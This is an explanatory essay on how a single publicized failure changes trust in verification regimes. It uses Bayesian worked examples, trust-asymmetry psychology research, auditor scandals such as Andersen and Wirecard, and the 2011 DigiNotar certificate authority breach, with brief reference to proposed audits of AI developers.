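# How One Publicized Failure Can Destroy Trust in a Verification Regime

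## What a verification regime does and how it can fail

A verification regime is the set of rules, checkers, instruments and records that outsiders use to learn whether a claim is true or whether someone is following a rule. People depend on these regimes when they cannot check for themselves. Someone who opens a bank's website cannot directly tell whether the page comes from the bank. A judge was not at the roadside when the driver took a breath test, and a government has no general right to inspect its neighbour's nuclear plants.

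When a verifier is found to have been wrong once, the people who relied on it have to decide whether to trust its other findings. Their responses have varied. In 2011, web browser makers stopped accepting certificates from DigiNotar, a Dutch company that hackers had broken into, but kept accepting those of its larger competitors. Courts have discarded whole batches of breath-test results over a single fault. The people now setting up audits of AI companies will eventually face a public failure too.

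### The parts of a regime

*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether parties are complying with an agreement. The definition also applies far beyond arms control. Every regime has a claimant, who asserts something or must follow a rule. The verifier is the person, body or instrument that checks the claim against evidence and issues a verdict, which is a single result such as a certificate, a breath reading or an audit opinion. The relying party is whoever acts on the verdict without checking the claim.

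The American standards agency NIST describes a relying party as one that relies on a verifier's assertion of a claimant's identity. Certificate authorities call the claimant a subscriber, and auditors call it an auditee. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how governments could check one another's compliance with rules on large-scale AI, uses the term "Prover".

| | Web certificate | Breath test | Treaty inspection | AI audit |
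|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Website operator, claiming a name and an encryption key | Driver, with a legal alcohol limit to keep | State, declaring its nuclear material | AI developer, making safety and security claims |
| Verifier | Certificate authority | Breath instrument and the agency that maintains it | International inspectorate | Independent auditor |
| Evidence | Proof that the applicant controls the site | Breath sample, calibration records | Plant records, measurements, seals, camera footage | Access to models, internal documents, staff interviews |
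| Verdict | Signed certificate | Reading | Yearly conclusion about the state | Audit report |
| Relying party | Browser, on its user's behalf | Court | Other governments | Customers, insurers, investors, regulators |

The breath test fits least well, because the driver may not have claimed anything. In that case, "verdict" means the number on the machine's printout, not the court's finding of guilt.

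A frontier AI audit, the subject of the last column, is an outside check of a leading AI developer's safety and security claims and practices, using non-public information. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose such audits for companies whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the state of the art. They argue that public information is not enough, because much of what matters is legitimately confidential and takes an expert to interpret.

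The term "verifier" often refers to more than one body. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) splits an audit into three stages, each of which may be done by a different body: developing the method, collecting evidence by that method, and judging the evidence and writing the report. The division matters when something goes wrong, because a bad method undermines every verdict based on it, while a careless site visit may undermine only one.

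### Ways of being wrong

A verifier can issue a false clearance, finding no violation when someone broke a rule, or a false alarm, finding a violation when nobody did. Unless its measurements improve, it can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

Nuclear accounting illustrates the trade-off between false alarms and false clearances. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compare the material in a plant with the plant's records, and the two never quite agree because no measurement is exact. The agency sets the probability of a false alarm before running the test. It generally keeps this low, at 1 per cent for instance, so that its staff don't spend their time investigating meaningless discrepancies. The number of false clearances then depends on the quality of the measurements.

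A hypothetical plant secretly diverts 8 kilograms of plutonium, the amount at which the IAEA cannot rule out that a bomb could be made. If measurement errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 kilograms, a test with a 1 per cent false alarm rate raises an alarm when about 4.7 kilograms or more appear to be missing, and it misses the diversion about 5 per cent of the time. If the standard deviation is 4 kilograms, the threshold rises to 9.3 kilograms and the test misses the same diversion 63 per cent of the time. The operators of an honest plant would notice no difference, because their chance of a false alarm is 1 per cent in both cases.

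Inspectors also seldom look at everything. The IAEA's detection probability combines the chance of picking a bad item with the chance of recognising it. If one of a hundred containers is a dummy and inspectors test fifty at random, they have a 50 per cent chance of picking it. If their instrument detects a dummy four times in five, their chance of catching it is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent. The agency usually plans such sampling for a detection probability of 20, 50 or 90 per cent, but notes that the actual probability can be lower when the instrument is imperfect.

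Even a verification regime that works as designed will issue some false clearances. UNIDIR argues that it can still deter cheating, because a violator can never be sure whether, or for how long, it will escape detection. The IAEA offers "credible" assurance and states that absolute assurance is impossible. Parties that rely on a regime tend to expect more. Brundage and colleagues point to the "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public treats an audit as a guarantee against fraud while auditors see their task as more limited. Outsiders can therefore mistake a miss that the designers expected for a breakdown of the regime.

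Knowing what caused an error usually helps relying parties judge which other verdicts to worry about more than knowing whether it was a false clearance or a false alarm.

Sometimes the instrument is faulty. A badly calibrated breath-testing machine reads high or low for everyone it tests, and these errors do not average out as random ones do. Every result is in doubt back to the last time someone can show the machine was accurate.

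In other cases the fault lies with the verifier. An intruder or a bribed employee can corrupt it and issue verdicts without checking anything. Capture happens more slowly, as the verifier comes to depend on the party it is supposed to check. Stein and colleagues write that auditors chosen by the audited company tend to be lenient because they want to be chosen again. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors draw most of their revenue from a few large clients. They also cite the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. Capture is harder to contain than a broken machine because it has no obvious starting date.

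Finally, the subject may evade a properly conducted check. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes false records, dummy fuel assemblies and "borrowing" material from another plant during an inspection. One remedy for borrowing is to inspect both plants at once. A cruder method is to leave the forbidden item out of the declaration. Inspectors may then correctly confirm that every declared item is in place and still miss the violation. Brundage and colleagues call the corresponding difficulty in AI audits the completeness problem: an auditor has to establish that the company has disclosed every relevant system and training run, not merely that the disclosed ones are in order. UNIDIR warns that a violator may even use the regime to claim a "clean bill of health", in which case the false clearance does more harm than no inspection.

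A verdict can also become outdated. AI developers change their systems constantly, and Brundage and colleagues expect that an accurate audit finding may mislead within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions no longer hold. A customer who still relies on the old report is no better off than if the auditor had made a mistake.

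The scope of a failure is the set of other verdicts that it gives reason to doubt. This can be much larger than the set of verdicts that are actually wrong. If 40 out of 10,000 certificates are fraudulent, only those 40 are in doubt when the authority knows which they are, but all 10,000 are in doubt when it doesn't. A common cause is something that several verdicts or verifiers share, such as a calibration solution, a piece of software, a method or a source of income, so that one fault can make all of the verdicts wrong together.

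### From a failure to the withdrawal of trust

People use "destroying trust" to describe at least four events that can follow a scandal, and any of them can happen without the next.

If a technician miscalibrates a county's breath instrument so that it reads 10 percent too high, the verifier has failed, even if nobody notices for years. The failure becomes an exposed failure when relying parties or the public learn of it, for example because the laboratory finds the fault and publishes it. Local judges may still trust the machine if, for example, every driver they convicted in that period had blown twice the legal limit, since the corrected readings would also be over the limit. If some readings were close to the limit, the judges may well lose confidence in the machine. But a statute may still require them to admit its results, and only the legislature or a higher court can change that.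 A relying party withdraws trust when it decides to stop accepting a verifier's verdicts, wholly or in part. In this county, that happens when a court with the power to refuse the readings does so.

The sequence can also start in the middle. A sound verifier can lose its reputation over a false accusation, and a government can reject an inspectorate for reasons unrelated to the inspectors' work. Confidence may also fall much further than the failure warrants. Brundage and colleagues cite the Chinese milk scandal of 2008 as a case in which distrust spread from company to company and could last for years, and they conclude that one prominent failure can damage the standing of a whole industry. The case is good evidence about the third event, loss of confidence, but weaker evidence about the fourth, because shoppers who distrust milk companies have not necessarily given up on food testing and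 may want more of it.

### Four outcomes

An exposed failure can end in one of four ways.

Relying parties may investigate a failure, correct the error and carry on, as the IAEA does when a discrepancy in the books proves to be a measurement error. They may discard some verdicts, for example every reading from one breath-testing machine between two dates, and keep the rest. They may remove one verifier, as happened to DigiNotar, while still accepting others that do the same work. Or they may abandon the whole regime and stop accepting verdicts of that kind from anyone.

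Public disillusion does not by itself lead governments to abandon verification. In a foreword to the United Nations' *Verification in all its aspects* (2007), the Secretary-General wrote that the cold-war motto about trust and verification "became tarnished" in the first years of the century. The panel of government experts whose report he was introducing still upheld the need for verification and recommended ways to improve it. After Enron, the United States continued to require audits of public companies, and Congress created a body to inspect and discipline the auditors.

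Graceful degradation means that a failure reduces what a regime can establish by a limited, known amount and leaves the rest usable. The clearest example is discarding a batch of verdicts, provided somebody can say where the batch begins and ends. Removing a verifier also qualifies if others can take over its work and relying parties can tell which verdicts they have lost. Abandonment is the opposite of graceful degradation. Absorption, in which the regime carries on, can look like graceful degradation but qualifies only if someone has traced the fault and found it to be small. If nobody has looked, the size of the loss is still unknown.

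Much of the difference between these outcomes comes down to four questions, and a relying party can put them to any exposed failure.

The question of scope is how many other verdicts are in doubt. Answering it largely means looking for common causes.

Rechecking those verdicts depends on retained evidence, meaning the samples, logs or data that someone kept for that purpose. A verifier can use this evidence to sort good verdicts from bad and shrink the scope after the event. If none was kept, relying parties have to accept or reject the doubtful verdicts together.

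In principle, every relying party decides for itself whether to withdraw trust, but this power is often concentrated. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate Policy and Certification Practices Framework* (Chokhani, Ford and colleagues, 2003), a guide to the rules under which certificate authorities work, leaves the decision on how far to rely on a certificate to the relying party or to whoever controls how relying parties use certificates. On the web that is usually the browser's maker, who can cut off an authority for millions of people with one software update. Under treaties, the power is more spread out. An international body may do the inspecting, but according to the United Nations panel, the states that are parties to the treaty are ultimately responsible for judging compliance, and they may disagree.

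Some relying parties have alternatives when they lose trust in a verifier. A browser that rejects one certificate authority can use others, and a website can buy a new certificate. States can supplement an inspectorate with their own satellites and other national means, though the United Nations panel notes that some have little capacity to do so and depend more on the shared arrangement. Where there is no substitute, a relying party may keep using a verifier it no longer believes in, or go without verification. The panel allowed for going without, suggesting that states may wish to proceed with an agreement by other means when they cannot verify it with confidence.

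## How far one failure should lower confidence, and how far it does

An exposed failure is evidence about the verifier, and a relying party usually has to decide how much weight to give it before anyone has traced the cause. Once the relying party has estimated a few quantities, it can use probability theory to calculate how much its confidence should change. The result can range from no change to near certainty that the verifier is bad, depending mostly on facts that news reports rarely include.

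### One miss, by Bayes' rule

Suppose there are two kinds of verifiers. Sound ones miss 1 per cent of the violations they have a chance to find, while unsound ones, with a broken instrument or bribed staff, miss 50 per cent. Outsiders can't tell them apart. A relying party thinks 5 per cent of verifiers are unsound and doesn't particularly suspect the one it uses. Then a journalist shows that this verifier cleared somebody who was breaking the rule.

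Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose 100 of 2,000 verifiers are unsound, and each verifier has one violation to find. Fifty of the unsound verifiers miss theirs, as do 19 of the 1,900 sound ones. Of the 69 verifiers that miss a violation, 50 are unsound. One exposed miss therefore raises the probability that a verifier is unsound from 5 per cent to about 72 per cent.

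The rule is shorter when written in odds. The odds that the verifier is unsound, given the evidence, equal the odds before the evidence times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the verifier is unsound divided by its probability if the verifier is sound. Here the odds start at 1 to 19 and the likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.01, or 50, so the new odds are 50 to 19.

The result depends heavily on the relying party's starting estimate. One that began by thinking only 1 per cent of verifiers were unsound would end at 34 per cent, and one that began at 20 per cent would end at 93 per cent. The result also depends on how hard violations are to detect. If even sound verifiers miss one violation in ten, the likelihood ratio drops to 5, and the probability that the verifier is unsound rises only from 5 to 21 per cent. In the plutonium example of the previous section, the test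 with the less precise instruments misses the diversion 63 per cent of the time even when everybody does the work properly. A miss there could raise the probability from 5 per cent to no more than about 8 per cent, because even the worst inspectorate can't miss more than 100 per cent of diversions.

The "expectations gap" in auditing includes the belief that a sound auditor never misses a fraud. Someone who believes this has in effect set the denominator of the likelihood ratio to zero, and will conclude from a single miss that the auditor is certainly unsound.

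Doubt about a verifier differs from doubt about its verdicts. Suppose that 10 per cent of subjects are violators and that the verifier never raises a false alarm. Before the exposure, its expected miss rate is 3.45 per cent (a 5 per cent chance that it misses 50 per cent of violators, plus a 95 per cent chance that it misses 1 per cent). Out of 10,000 subjects, it clears all 9,000 honest ones and about 35 of the 1,000 violators, so a cleared subject has about a 0.4 per cent chance of being a violator. After the exposure, the expected miss rate is 36.5 per cent. The verifier then clears about 365 violators, and a cleared subject's chance of being one rises to 3.9 per cent.

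So the relying party should think that the verifier is probably bad but that any one of its clearances is probably right, because most subjects were honest to begin with. A clearance used to lower the chance that a subject was a violator from 10 per cent to 0.4 per cent, and now lowers it only to 3.9 per cent.

### The violations nobody counted

In that example, the relying party knew of one violation and nothing else. In a variant of it, 20 violations have come to light over the years, and the verifier caught 19 of them.

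Each catch is evidence too. A sound verifier catches a violation 99 per cent of the time and an unsound one 50 per cent, so each catch multiplies the odds of "unsound" by 0.5/0.99, which roughly halves them. A miss multiplies those odds by 50, so six catches are enough to cancel it. After nineteen catches and one miss, the probability that the verifier is unsound falls to about six in a million, and the chance that a cleared subject is a violator falls to 0.1 per cent, which is lower than before the relying party knew anything about the record.

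Assuming only two kinds of verifier makes this one look better than it should, because a mediocre verifier might also miss one violation in 20. If relying parties allow for a third kind that misses 10 per cent of violations, and give it a starting probability of 5 per cent, the same record raises its probability to about 8 per cent. That result is still only a mild reason for concern and is far below 72 per cent.

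How far one failure should lower confidence in a verifier depends on how many violations it had a chance to catch, which is the denominator of its miss rate. One miss out of twenty should lower confidence less than one miss out of one, but both make the same headline.

The denominator is hard to count because a verifier knows about every violation it catches, but a missed violation comes to light only if somebody else finds it, such as a whistleblower or a foreign intelligence service. Suppose that one missed violation in ten is ever exposed. An unsound verifier will then show the public one miss for every ten catches, and a sound one will show one miss for every 990. For a public record of 19 catches and one miss, Bayes' rule now gives a 44 per cent probability that the verifier is unsound. The naive count gave six in a million, and the whole difference comes from the assumption about unexposed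 failures. A verifier can avoid the problem by planting test violations and counting how many it catches.

Publicity can also make a failure seem more informative than it is. A large verifier with 500 violations to find will miss about five of them even if it is sound, and has a 99.3 per cent chance of missing at least one. Someone who learns only that such a verifier has failed at some point has learned almost nothing, and should still put the chance that it is unsound at 5 per cent. Newspaper readers who see the failures but never the catches will find this hard to believe.

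| What the relying party knows | Probability that the verifier is unsound | Chance that a cleared subject is a violator |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% | 0.4% |
| One exposed miss | 72% | 3.9% |
| One miss and 19 catches, with every violation known | 0.0006% | 0.1% |
| One miss and 19 catches, with one miss in ten ever exposed | 44% | 2.5% |
| At least one miss somewhere among 500 violations | 5% | 0.4% |

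The accounting firm EY became a real case of this in 2020, when several of its audit clients, including the German payments company Wirecard, were involved in financial scandals. Commentators asked whether something in EY's approach explained the pattern. The D&O Diary's *Financial scandals involve Ernst Young audit clients* (2020) raised the possibility of coincidence, noting that EY had more than 150,000 audit clients. That total is useful context, but a better denominator would be the number of clients that were falsifying their accounts. A relying party would want to know that number and how many of those clients EY caught, but nobody has either figure.

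### How people respond to bad news

Psychologists have measured how people revise their trust in the managers of a hazard after good and bad news. Most later researchers argue with a study by Paul Slovic and his colleagues. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) used that study to support what he called the asymmetry principle, that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He wrote that trust "can be destroyed in an instant by a single mishap or mistake".

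The researchers gave 103 people 45 hypothetical news events about an imagined nuclear power plant and asked whether each would raise or lower their trust in its management, and by how much. Some events were good (the plant keeps careful records, an inspector works on site) and some were bad (the plant delayed its safety inspections, an official lied to the government). Slovic published only the share of people who chose the most extreme answers. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, analyzed the full data, which used a scale of seven points in each direction. The bad events lowered trust by 4.73 points on average and the good ones raised it by 3.07. Falsified records lowered trust the most. A local board with the power to close the plant raised it the most, while gifts to local charities had almost no effect.

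The Bayesian example is asymmetrical too, so this does not prove that people overreact. One miss raises the probability that the verifier is unsound from 5 per cent to 72 per cent, while one catch lowers it only to 2.6 per cent. When sound verifiers seldom fail, a failure is far more informative than a success, so even a statistician who reasoned correctly would lose trust faster than she gained it.

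The survey's design also matters because respondents rated each event as though it were the only one, according to the record deposited with the data, Slovic's *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (1998). This put them in the position of a relying party who knows of one miss but not how many checks were made. Slovic made a similar point when he argued that bad events tend to be specific and well defined, while good ones are blurry. He asked how many positive events one should count for a day on which a nuclear plant runs safely.

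Slovic had earlier described such news as having "signal value", meaning how much people can learn from an accident about the chance of similar or worse ones. A train crash that kills many people may cause little alarm beyond the families and the railway, because everyone already knows roughly how often trains crash. But a small accident at a reactor can cause enormous alarm, because people take it as a warning about a system they don't understand. Signal value is close to what the likelihood ratio measures, and it explains why a trivial error by an unfamiliar verifier can damage trust so badly, because the public has no past results to weigh against the error.

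Later studies showed that the asymmetry depends a lot on what people thought beforehand. In *New Information and Social Trust*, Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002) ran two surveys, one on the nuclear industry and one on the food supply industry. People who already distrusted an industry reported less trust than others after both bad and good news. In the nuclear survey, distrustful people judged bad news more informative than good news, and more informative than trusting people did.

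Many people dislike nuclear power, so bad news about a reactor may have had more effect than good news in Slovic's study partly because it agreed with what they already believed. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, tried to separate the effect of bad news from that of prior beliefs. They surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food, which most of the public opposed. Bad news had more effect overall, as in Slovic's study, but people with clear views for or against the technology mostly interpreted the events in line with those views. Only people in the middle still gave more weight to bad news apparently because it was bad.

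In a neater test, Eiser, White and their colleagues wrote six good and six bad events and told participants that these had happened either in the nuclear industry or in the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. Bad news affected trust in the nuclear industry more than good news did, but the reverse was true for the pharmaceutical industry. People's existing views seem to matter after real accidents too. Eiser had surveyed people living about 16 kilometres from a British nuclear plant shortly before the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and he questioned them again afterwards. Opposition had grown modestly, and people's earlier views were the best predictor of their later ones.

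Some of this is reasonable, because two people who start with different opinions of a verifier should end with different opinions after the same failure, as the figures of 34, 72 and 93 per cent above show. But it is a mistake to count the prior opinion twice, first as the starting point and then as a reason to inflate or dismiss the new evidence. Distrustful people who treat bad news as unusually informative may be making this mistake, and so may loyal people who explain it away. Even so, Conchie and Burns, in *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organizations*, again found the asymmetry among 393 student nurses, whose trust in the managers of workplace risks fell more readily than it rose.

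### Which failures people forgive

Most of these studies compared good news with bad. Eiser and White also compared two kinds of error, misses and false alarms. In one experiment, 64 people rated eight events at a nuclear plant. In each event, the managers had found a real danger, missed one, raised a false alarm, or correctly judged that all was well, and had either been open about it or kept it quiet.

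Openness and erring on the side of caution made a significant difference to trust overall, but whether the managers had been right did not. When managers shut the plant and warned residents of a danger that turned out to be a fault in the warning system, trust in them rose more than when they had openly dealt with a real danger. An admitted miss lowered trust only somewhat, even when the managers had ignored corrosion in a storage tank and caused a toxic release. Only the concealed miss produced the kind of collapse that Slovic described.

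White and Johnson (2010), in *The Intuitive Detection Theorist (IDT) Model of Trust in Hazard Managers*, later pooled three experiments and four surveys by two research teams and found support for the idea that people judge hazard managers on accuracy, caution and openness. People's forgiveness for false alarms probably has limits. Eiser and White tested only single events, and they point to the story of the boy who cried wolf, in which repeated false alarms destroy trust. They also studied technological hazards, where a false alarm leads to an evacuation or the loss of a day's output. Convicting a driver on a false breath reading does much more harm, and a court that presumes innocence is supposed to prefer letting a guilty driver go to convicting an innocent one.

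In a follow-up experiment, when a particular doctor wrongly judged a situation to be safe, participants lost trust in that doctor and, to a smaller extent, in doctors generally. The researchers called these results preliminary. They proposed that participants had trusted the doctor as the holder of a role, so the error reflected on the system that had put the doctor there. Losing some trust in other doctors is reasonable up to a point, because doctors share medical schools and licensing boards, and if the fault lies in those, other doctors will have it too.

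The experiments are weakened by asking people how they would feel about imaginary events, since ticking a box marked "much less trust" had no consequences for them.

### What investors and clients do

Financial markets offer a test in which people lose money if they are wrong. Investors rely on auditors to confirm company accounts. If an auditor turns out to have missed a large fraud, investors may start to doubt the accounts of its other clients, and those clients' shares should fall even if nothing has changed at the companies. Researchers look for this fall with an event study, which measures abnormal returns in the days around a piece of news. An abnormal return is the part of a share's price movement that the overall market's movement doesn't explain.

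The most cited case is Arthur Andersen, which audited the American energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in late 2001. On 10 January 2002 Andersen admitted that its staff had destroyed documents about the Enron audit. Chaney and Philipich (2002), in *Shredded Reputation*, found that the shares of Andersen's other clients did significantly worse than expected over the next three days. Vanderbilt University's summary of their work, *Vanderbilt study ties public perception of auditor reputation to companies' market value* (2002), put the fall at 2 per cent, or an average of $37.1 million per client, and at 4 per cent for clients of the Houston office, which had audited Enron. Investors reasoning about common causes should have some doubt about the whole firm and more about the office where the trouble was, and these falls fit that pattern.

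Houston is also the centre of the American oil industry, and Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*, pointed out that oil prices dropped sharply in the same days. Andersen's clients were in a different mix of industries from those of the other big firms, and its Houston clients differed again from the rest. Combined with the drop in oil prices, this produced much worse returns for Andersen's clients, and worse still for the Houston ones, even if nobody doubted an audit. If this explanation is right, little or none of the implied loss of more than $10 billion across 284 clients was a penalty for shredding. Nelson and colleagues also examined two other Enron-related events and found little sign of a reputation effect. Handley-Schachler and Li, in *International effects of the Andersen accounting and auditing scandals*, found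 no significant effect in Britain or the United States, and a brief one in Australia.

Even a clear fall in the share prices of Andersen's clients would have been hard to interpret. American shareholders can sue an auditor when accounts prove false, and an auditor close to ruin can pay them less compensation. Client shares could fall for that reason alone.

Germany gives a better test, because its law has long protected auditors from most such lawsuits. ComROAD, listed on the Frankfurt exchange's market for young growth companies, had reported largely fictitious sales through a sham firm in Asia. Its auditor, KPMG, resigned in February 2002 and later withdrew its clean opinions on three years of accounts. Weber, Willenborg and Zhang (2008), in *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?*, found that KPMG's other German clients lost about 3 per cent of their market value over the events of the scandal,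 and more where investors particularly needed a good audit. More clients than usual also left KPMG that year, most of them small and recently listed, like ComROAD.

This is the strongest evidence that doubt about one audit spreads to others. Oil prices can't explain why the damage was greatest where audit quality mattered most. Doubt also spread more to cases that resembled the failed one, which are roughly the cases a common cause would have affected, if there was one. KPMG seems to have understood what its clients were worried about. *Auswirkungen des Wirecard-Skandals auf die Reputation des Abschlussprüfers* (Koch and Großeastroth, 2022), a German study of how the scandal affected the reputation of Wirecard's auditor, reports that KPMG announced it would re-examine the accounts of every client on that same market.

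Investors could lose most of their faith in an auditor and still mark its clients' shares down by only a few per cent, so the 3 per cent fall for KPMG's clients may reflect a large loss of trust. In the worked example, one exposed miss makes the verifier look probably unsound but raises the chance that a cleared subject is a violator by only 3.5 percentage points. If discovery of a fraud would make a company's shares worthless, that increase should lower their price by about 3.5 per cent. The example's figures are invented, so the near match with the fall for KPMG's clients is a coincidence.

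The Wirecard case shows that relying parties can be slow to act. EY, Wirecard's auditor since 2009, refused to approve the latest accounts in June 2020 because it could find no evidence for €1.9 billion supposedly held in escrow accounts. Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later. In a magazine survey, 40 per cent of German executives said they would not hire EY as an auditor in future. Koch and Großeastroth examined the 90 companies in Germany's two main share indices. In 2021 EY neither won nor lost an audit among them. In 2022 it won none and lost eight, about a third of the total, and no rotation rule forced any of the eight to leave.

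The paper suggests two reasons for the delay: companies may have waited to see what else came out, and the legal procedure for choosing a new auditor can take most of a year.

Shareholders, who vote on the auditor every year, hardly reacted. Votes against EY averaged 3.2 per cent before the scandal and 2.6 per cent after it, and the difference from other auditors' results was not significant. The two main firms that advise large investors on how to vote kept recommending EY. But at the eight companies that left EY, opposition had averaged 5.4 per cent before Wirecard collapsed, compared with 1.2 per cent at the companies that stayed. As in the psychology experiments, the scandal seems to have influenced the people who were already unhappy.

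In the United States, *Does the Business Press Inform Investors* (2020) covers bad press about the four largest audit firms generally, so the oil price in any single week cannot explain its results. When a firm received more negative coverage, more shareholder votes went against it, and its clients' share prices responded less to their reported earnings. Client shares also fell on the day of the news. These associations cannot show whether readers were responding to the coverage or to the underlying events.

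Regulators took longer to act than clients did. Germany's audit watchdog fined EY €500,000 in 2023 and barred it from taking on new listed clients for two years. EY dropped its appeal the following year but still disputed some of the findings. By then, EY had lost a significant share of the market among Germany's largest companies, according to The Irish Times' *German watchdog finds EY's Wirecard audits grossly negligent* (2024). Lawsuits over its role were still unresolved in October 2026. That month, Germany's highest civil court threw out a model case on behalf of investors, and their lawyers planned to revive the individual suits, *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026) reported. Companies that wanted a settled answer about EY before choosing an auditor would have had to wait more than six years.

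### When a sharp loss of trust is justified

A relying party can have good reason to drop a verifier without being sure that it is bad, depending largely on the stakes. Suppose that accepting an honest subject brings a gain of 1, accepting a violator brings a loss of 100, and refusing someone brings neither. Accepting cleared subjects is then worthwhile only if fewer than about 1 per cent of them are violators. In the worked example, one exposed miss raises the estimated share from 0.4 to 3.9 per cent, so the relying party should stop accepting the verifier's clearances at once. A relying party that would lose only 10 by accepting a violator has a limit of about 9 per cent and should continue accepting them. Both are responding reasonably to the same beliefs about the verifier. If another verifier with a clean record is available at the same price, both should switch.

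A sharp fall in confidence is also rational when a sound verifier would rarely fail in that way. A competent auditor might miss forged bank letters but would not shred the file, so the news about Andersen's documents had a high likelihood ratio regardless of how oil prices affected its clients' shares. Concealment also justifies a large loss of confidence because a verifier that hid one miss may have hidden others, which makes its record of catches weaker evidence of its reliability.

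A long record can also lose its force for a more innocent reason, which is that the verifier has changed. The calculation with 19 catches assumes that the same verifier made the catches and the miss. If the failure followed a break-in or a change of software, the earlier catches are evidence about an arrangement that no longer exists, and the relying party is back to knowing about one miss without knowing out of how many cases.

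Overreaction is most likely when a verifier is large and busy, its error rate is known or could be, and its latest miss fits that rate. Dropping it for a competitor with a shorter record may mean moving to a verifier whose misses nobody has found yet. People also overreact when they extend their doubt to verifiers that share nothing relevant with the one that failed. And if they punish an admitted miss as severely as a hidden one, they give every verifier a reason to hide its next miss. The experiments suggest that most people punish an admitted miss less severely, though they may act differently outside an experiment.

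Reacting too little is also a mistake, and the evidence that people do it is about as good as the evidence that they overreact. People who trusted an industry discounted bad news about it, and most of EY's large clients were still with the firm two years after Wirecard. Some may have had good reasons to stay, since a board can question its auditor and check the quality of its own audit. Ordinary shareholders can't do that, and had little to go on except the scandal and the advice to vote as before.

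## Unknown scope: why browsers removed DigiNotar but kept larger authorities

When a certificate authority fails, a browser maker has to decide how much less to trust it on behalf of everyone who uses the browser. Keeping a bad authority may let strangers read users' email, but dropping a good one triggers warnings on thousands of working websites. The makers of the main browsers have faced this choice repeatedly since 2011, and their decisions have depended largely on whether anyone could tell how far the failure reached.

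### How a browser comes to trust a website

Every website that offers encrypted connections has two linked keys, a private key that the operator keeps secret and a public key that the operator publishes. Anyone with the public key can check that the other party holds the private one, so a visitor's browser has to find out whether the public key it received belongs to, for example, google.com. The browser checks this in five steps.

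1. The website's operator sends the public key to a certificate authority and proves control of the site's name. For the cheapest certificates, replying to an email at the address registered for the name may be enough.
2. The authority creates a certificate, a small file that lists the name, the public key, a serial number and the dates between which the certificate is valid. It signs the file with its own private key.
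3. The browser's maker has already built in a list of the authorities it accepts, called a root store. An authority on the list usually keeps its main key, the root, for signing the certificates of "intermediate" authorities, and these sign the certificates of websites.
4. When somebody visits the site, the site sends its certificate together with the intermediate's. The browser checks each signature back to a root on its list, and checks that the name matches and the dates are current.
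5. The browser may also check whether the authority has revoked the certificate, which means cancelling it early. In 2011 browsers usually did this by sending the serial number to the authority's own server.

None of these steps checks whether the owner of google.com hired the authority that signed the certificate. Asghari, van Eeten and colleagues point out in *Security Economics in the HTTPS Value Chain* that any authority can sign a certificate for any name, and that the browser accepts a second certificate for a site as readily as the one its owner bought. In the early 2010s, somewhere between 250 and 700 organisations in 57 countries could issue certificates that browsers accepted.

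The regime was therefore only as strong as its weakest authority. Because one signature was enough, each additional authority gave attackers another possible source of forged certificates, whereas in other regimes having several verifiers often gives some protection against a bad one. A bank that paid for the most careful authority was no safer from a forged certificate than one that bought the cheapest.

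### The break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar started in 1998 as a collaboration between Dutch notaries. By 2011 it sold website certificates, electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones, and certificates for the Dutch government's online services. After the break-in became public, the security firm Fox-IT investigated it, first for DigiNotar and then for the Dutch interior ministry. *Black Tulip*, Fox-IT's final report (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), reconstructed the events from about 400 disk images.

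The intruder entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011 through two web servers running outdated software. DigiNotar kept its certificate servers in a secure room, on a part of the network with no direct connection to the internet, but the intruder tunnelled through other machines and reached them on 1 July. The intruder first tried to sign certificates the next day. On 10 July an attempt succeeded, producing a certificate for any address ending in google.com, and by that night the intruder had made 283 rogue certificates.

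On 19 July, an automatic test that had stopped working was running again, and DigiNotar found certificates that did not match its office records. Staff began revoking them the same day, but the intruder was still inside and made another 124 on 20 July. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), Fox-IT's interim report, lists three batches of revocations, totalling 332 certificates by 27 July. DigiNotar then believed that it had contained the problem and told neither the browser makers nor the public.

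DigiNotar had missed at least one certificate for Google. Its serial number survived only in a deleted database file that Fox-IT later recovered. From 4 August, somebody used the certificate on a large scale to intercept traffic between Google and people in Iran. The attacker probably planted false entries in the servers that translate website names into network addresses, so that people who typed a Google address reached a fake site. Their browsers accepted the site. Many of the browsers also checked the certificate's status with DigiNotar's server, which returned "good" 654,313 times. The server returned this status for any serial number that DigiNotar had not revoked, including one it had no record of issuing.

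Fox-IT later used those queries to estimate the damage. They came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95 per cent of them in Iran. The count is only a rough guide to the number of victims, because several people can share an address and some older browsers never sent the query. Whoever ran the fake site could have collected passwords, read stored email and used the email accounts to reset passwords on other services.

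On 28 August, a Gmail user in Iran posted a Chrome warning on a Google help forum. Chrome had an extra check only for Google's own certificates, so it flagged a certificate that an ordinary signature check would have accepted. The failure came to light because one relying party happened to have independent information about which certificates were genuine.

### Why a clean log proved nothing

Fox-IT identified 531 rogue certificates. The databases on DigiNotar's servers held about 124,000 certificates, including expired and test ones, so the known rogue certificates were less than 0.5% of the total.

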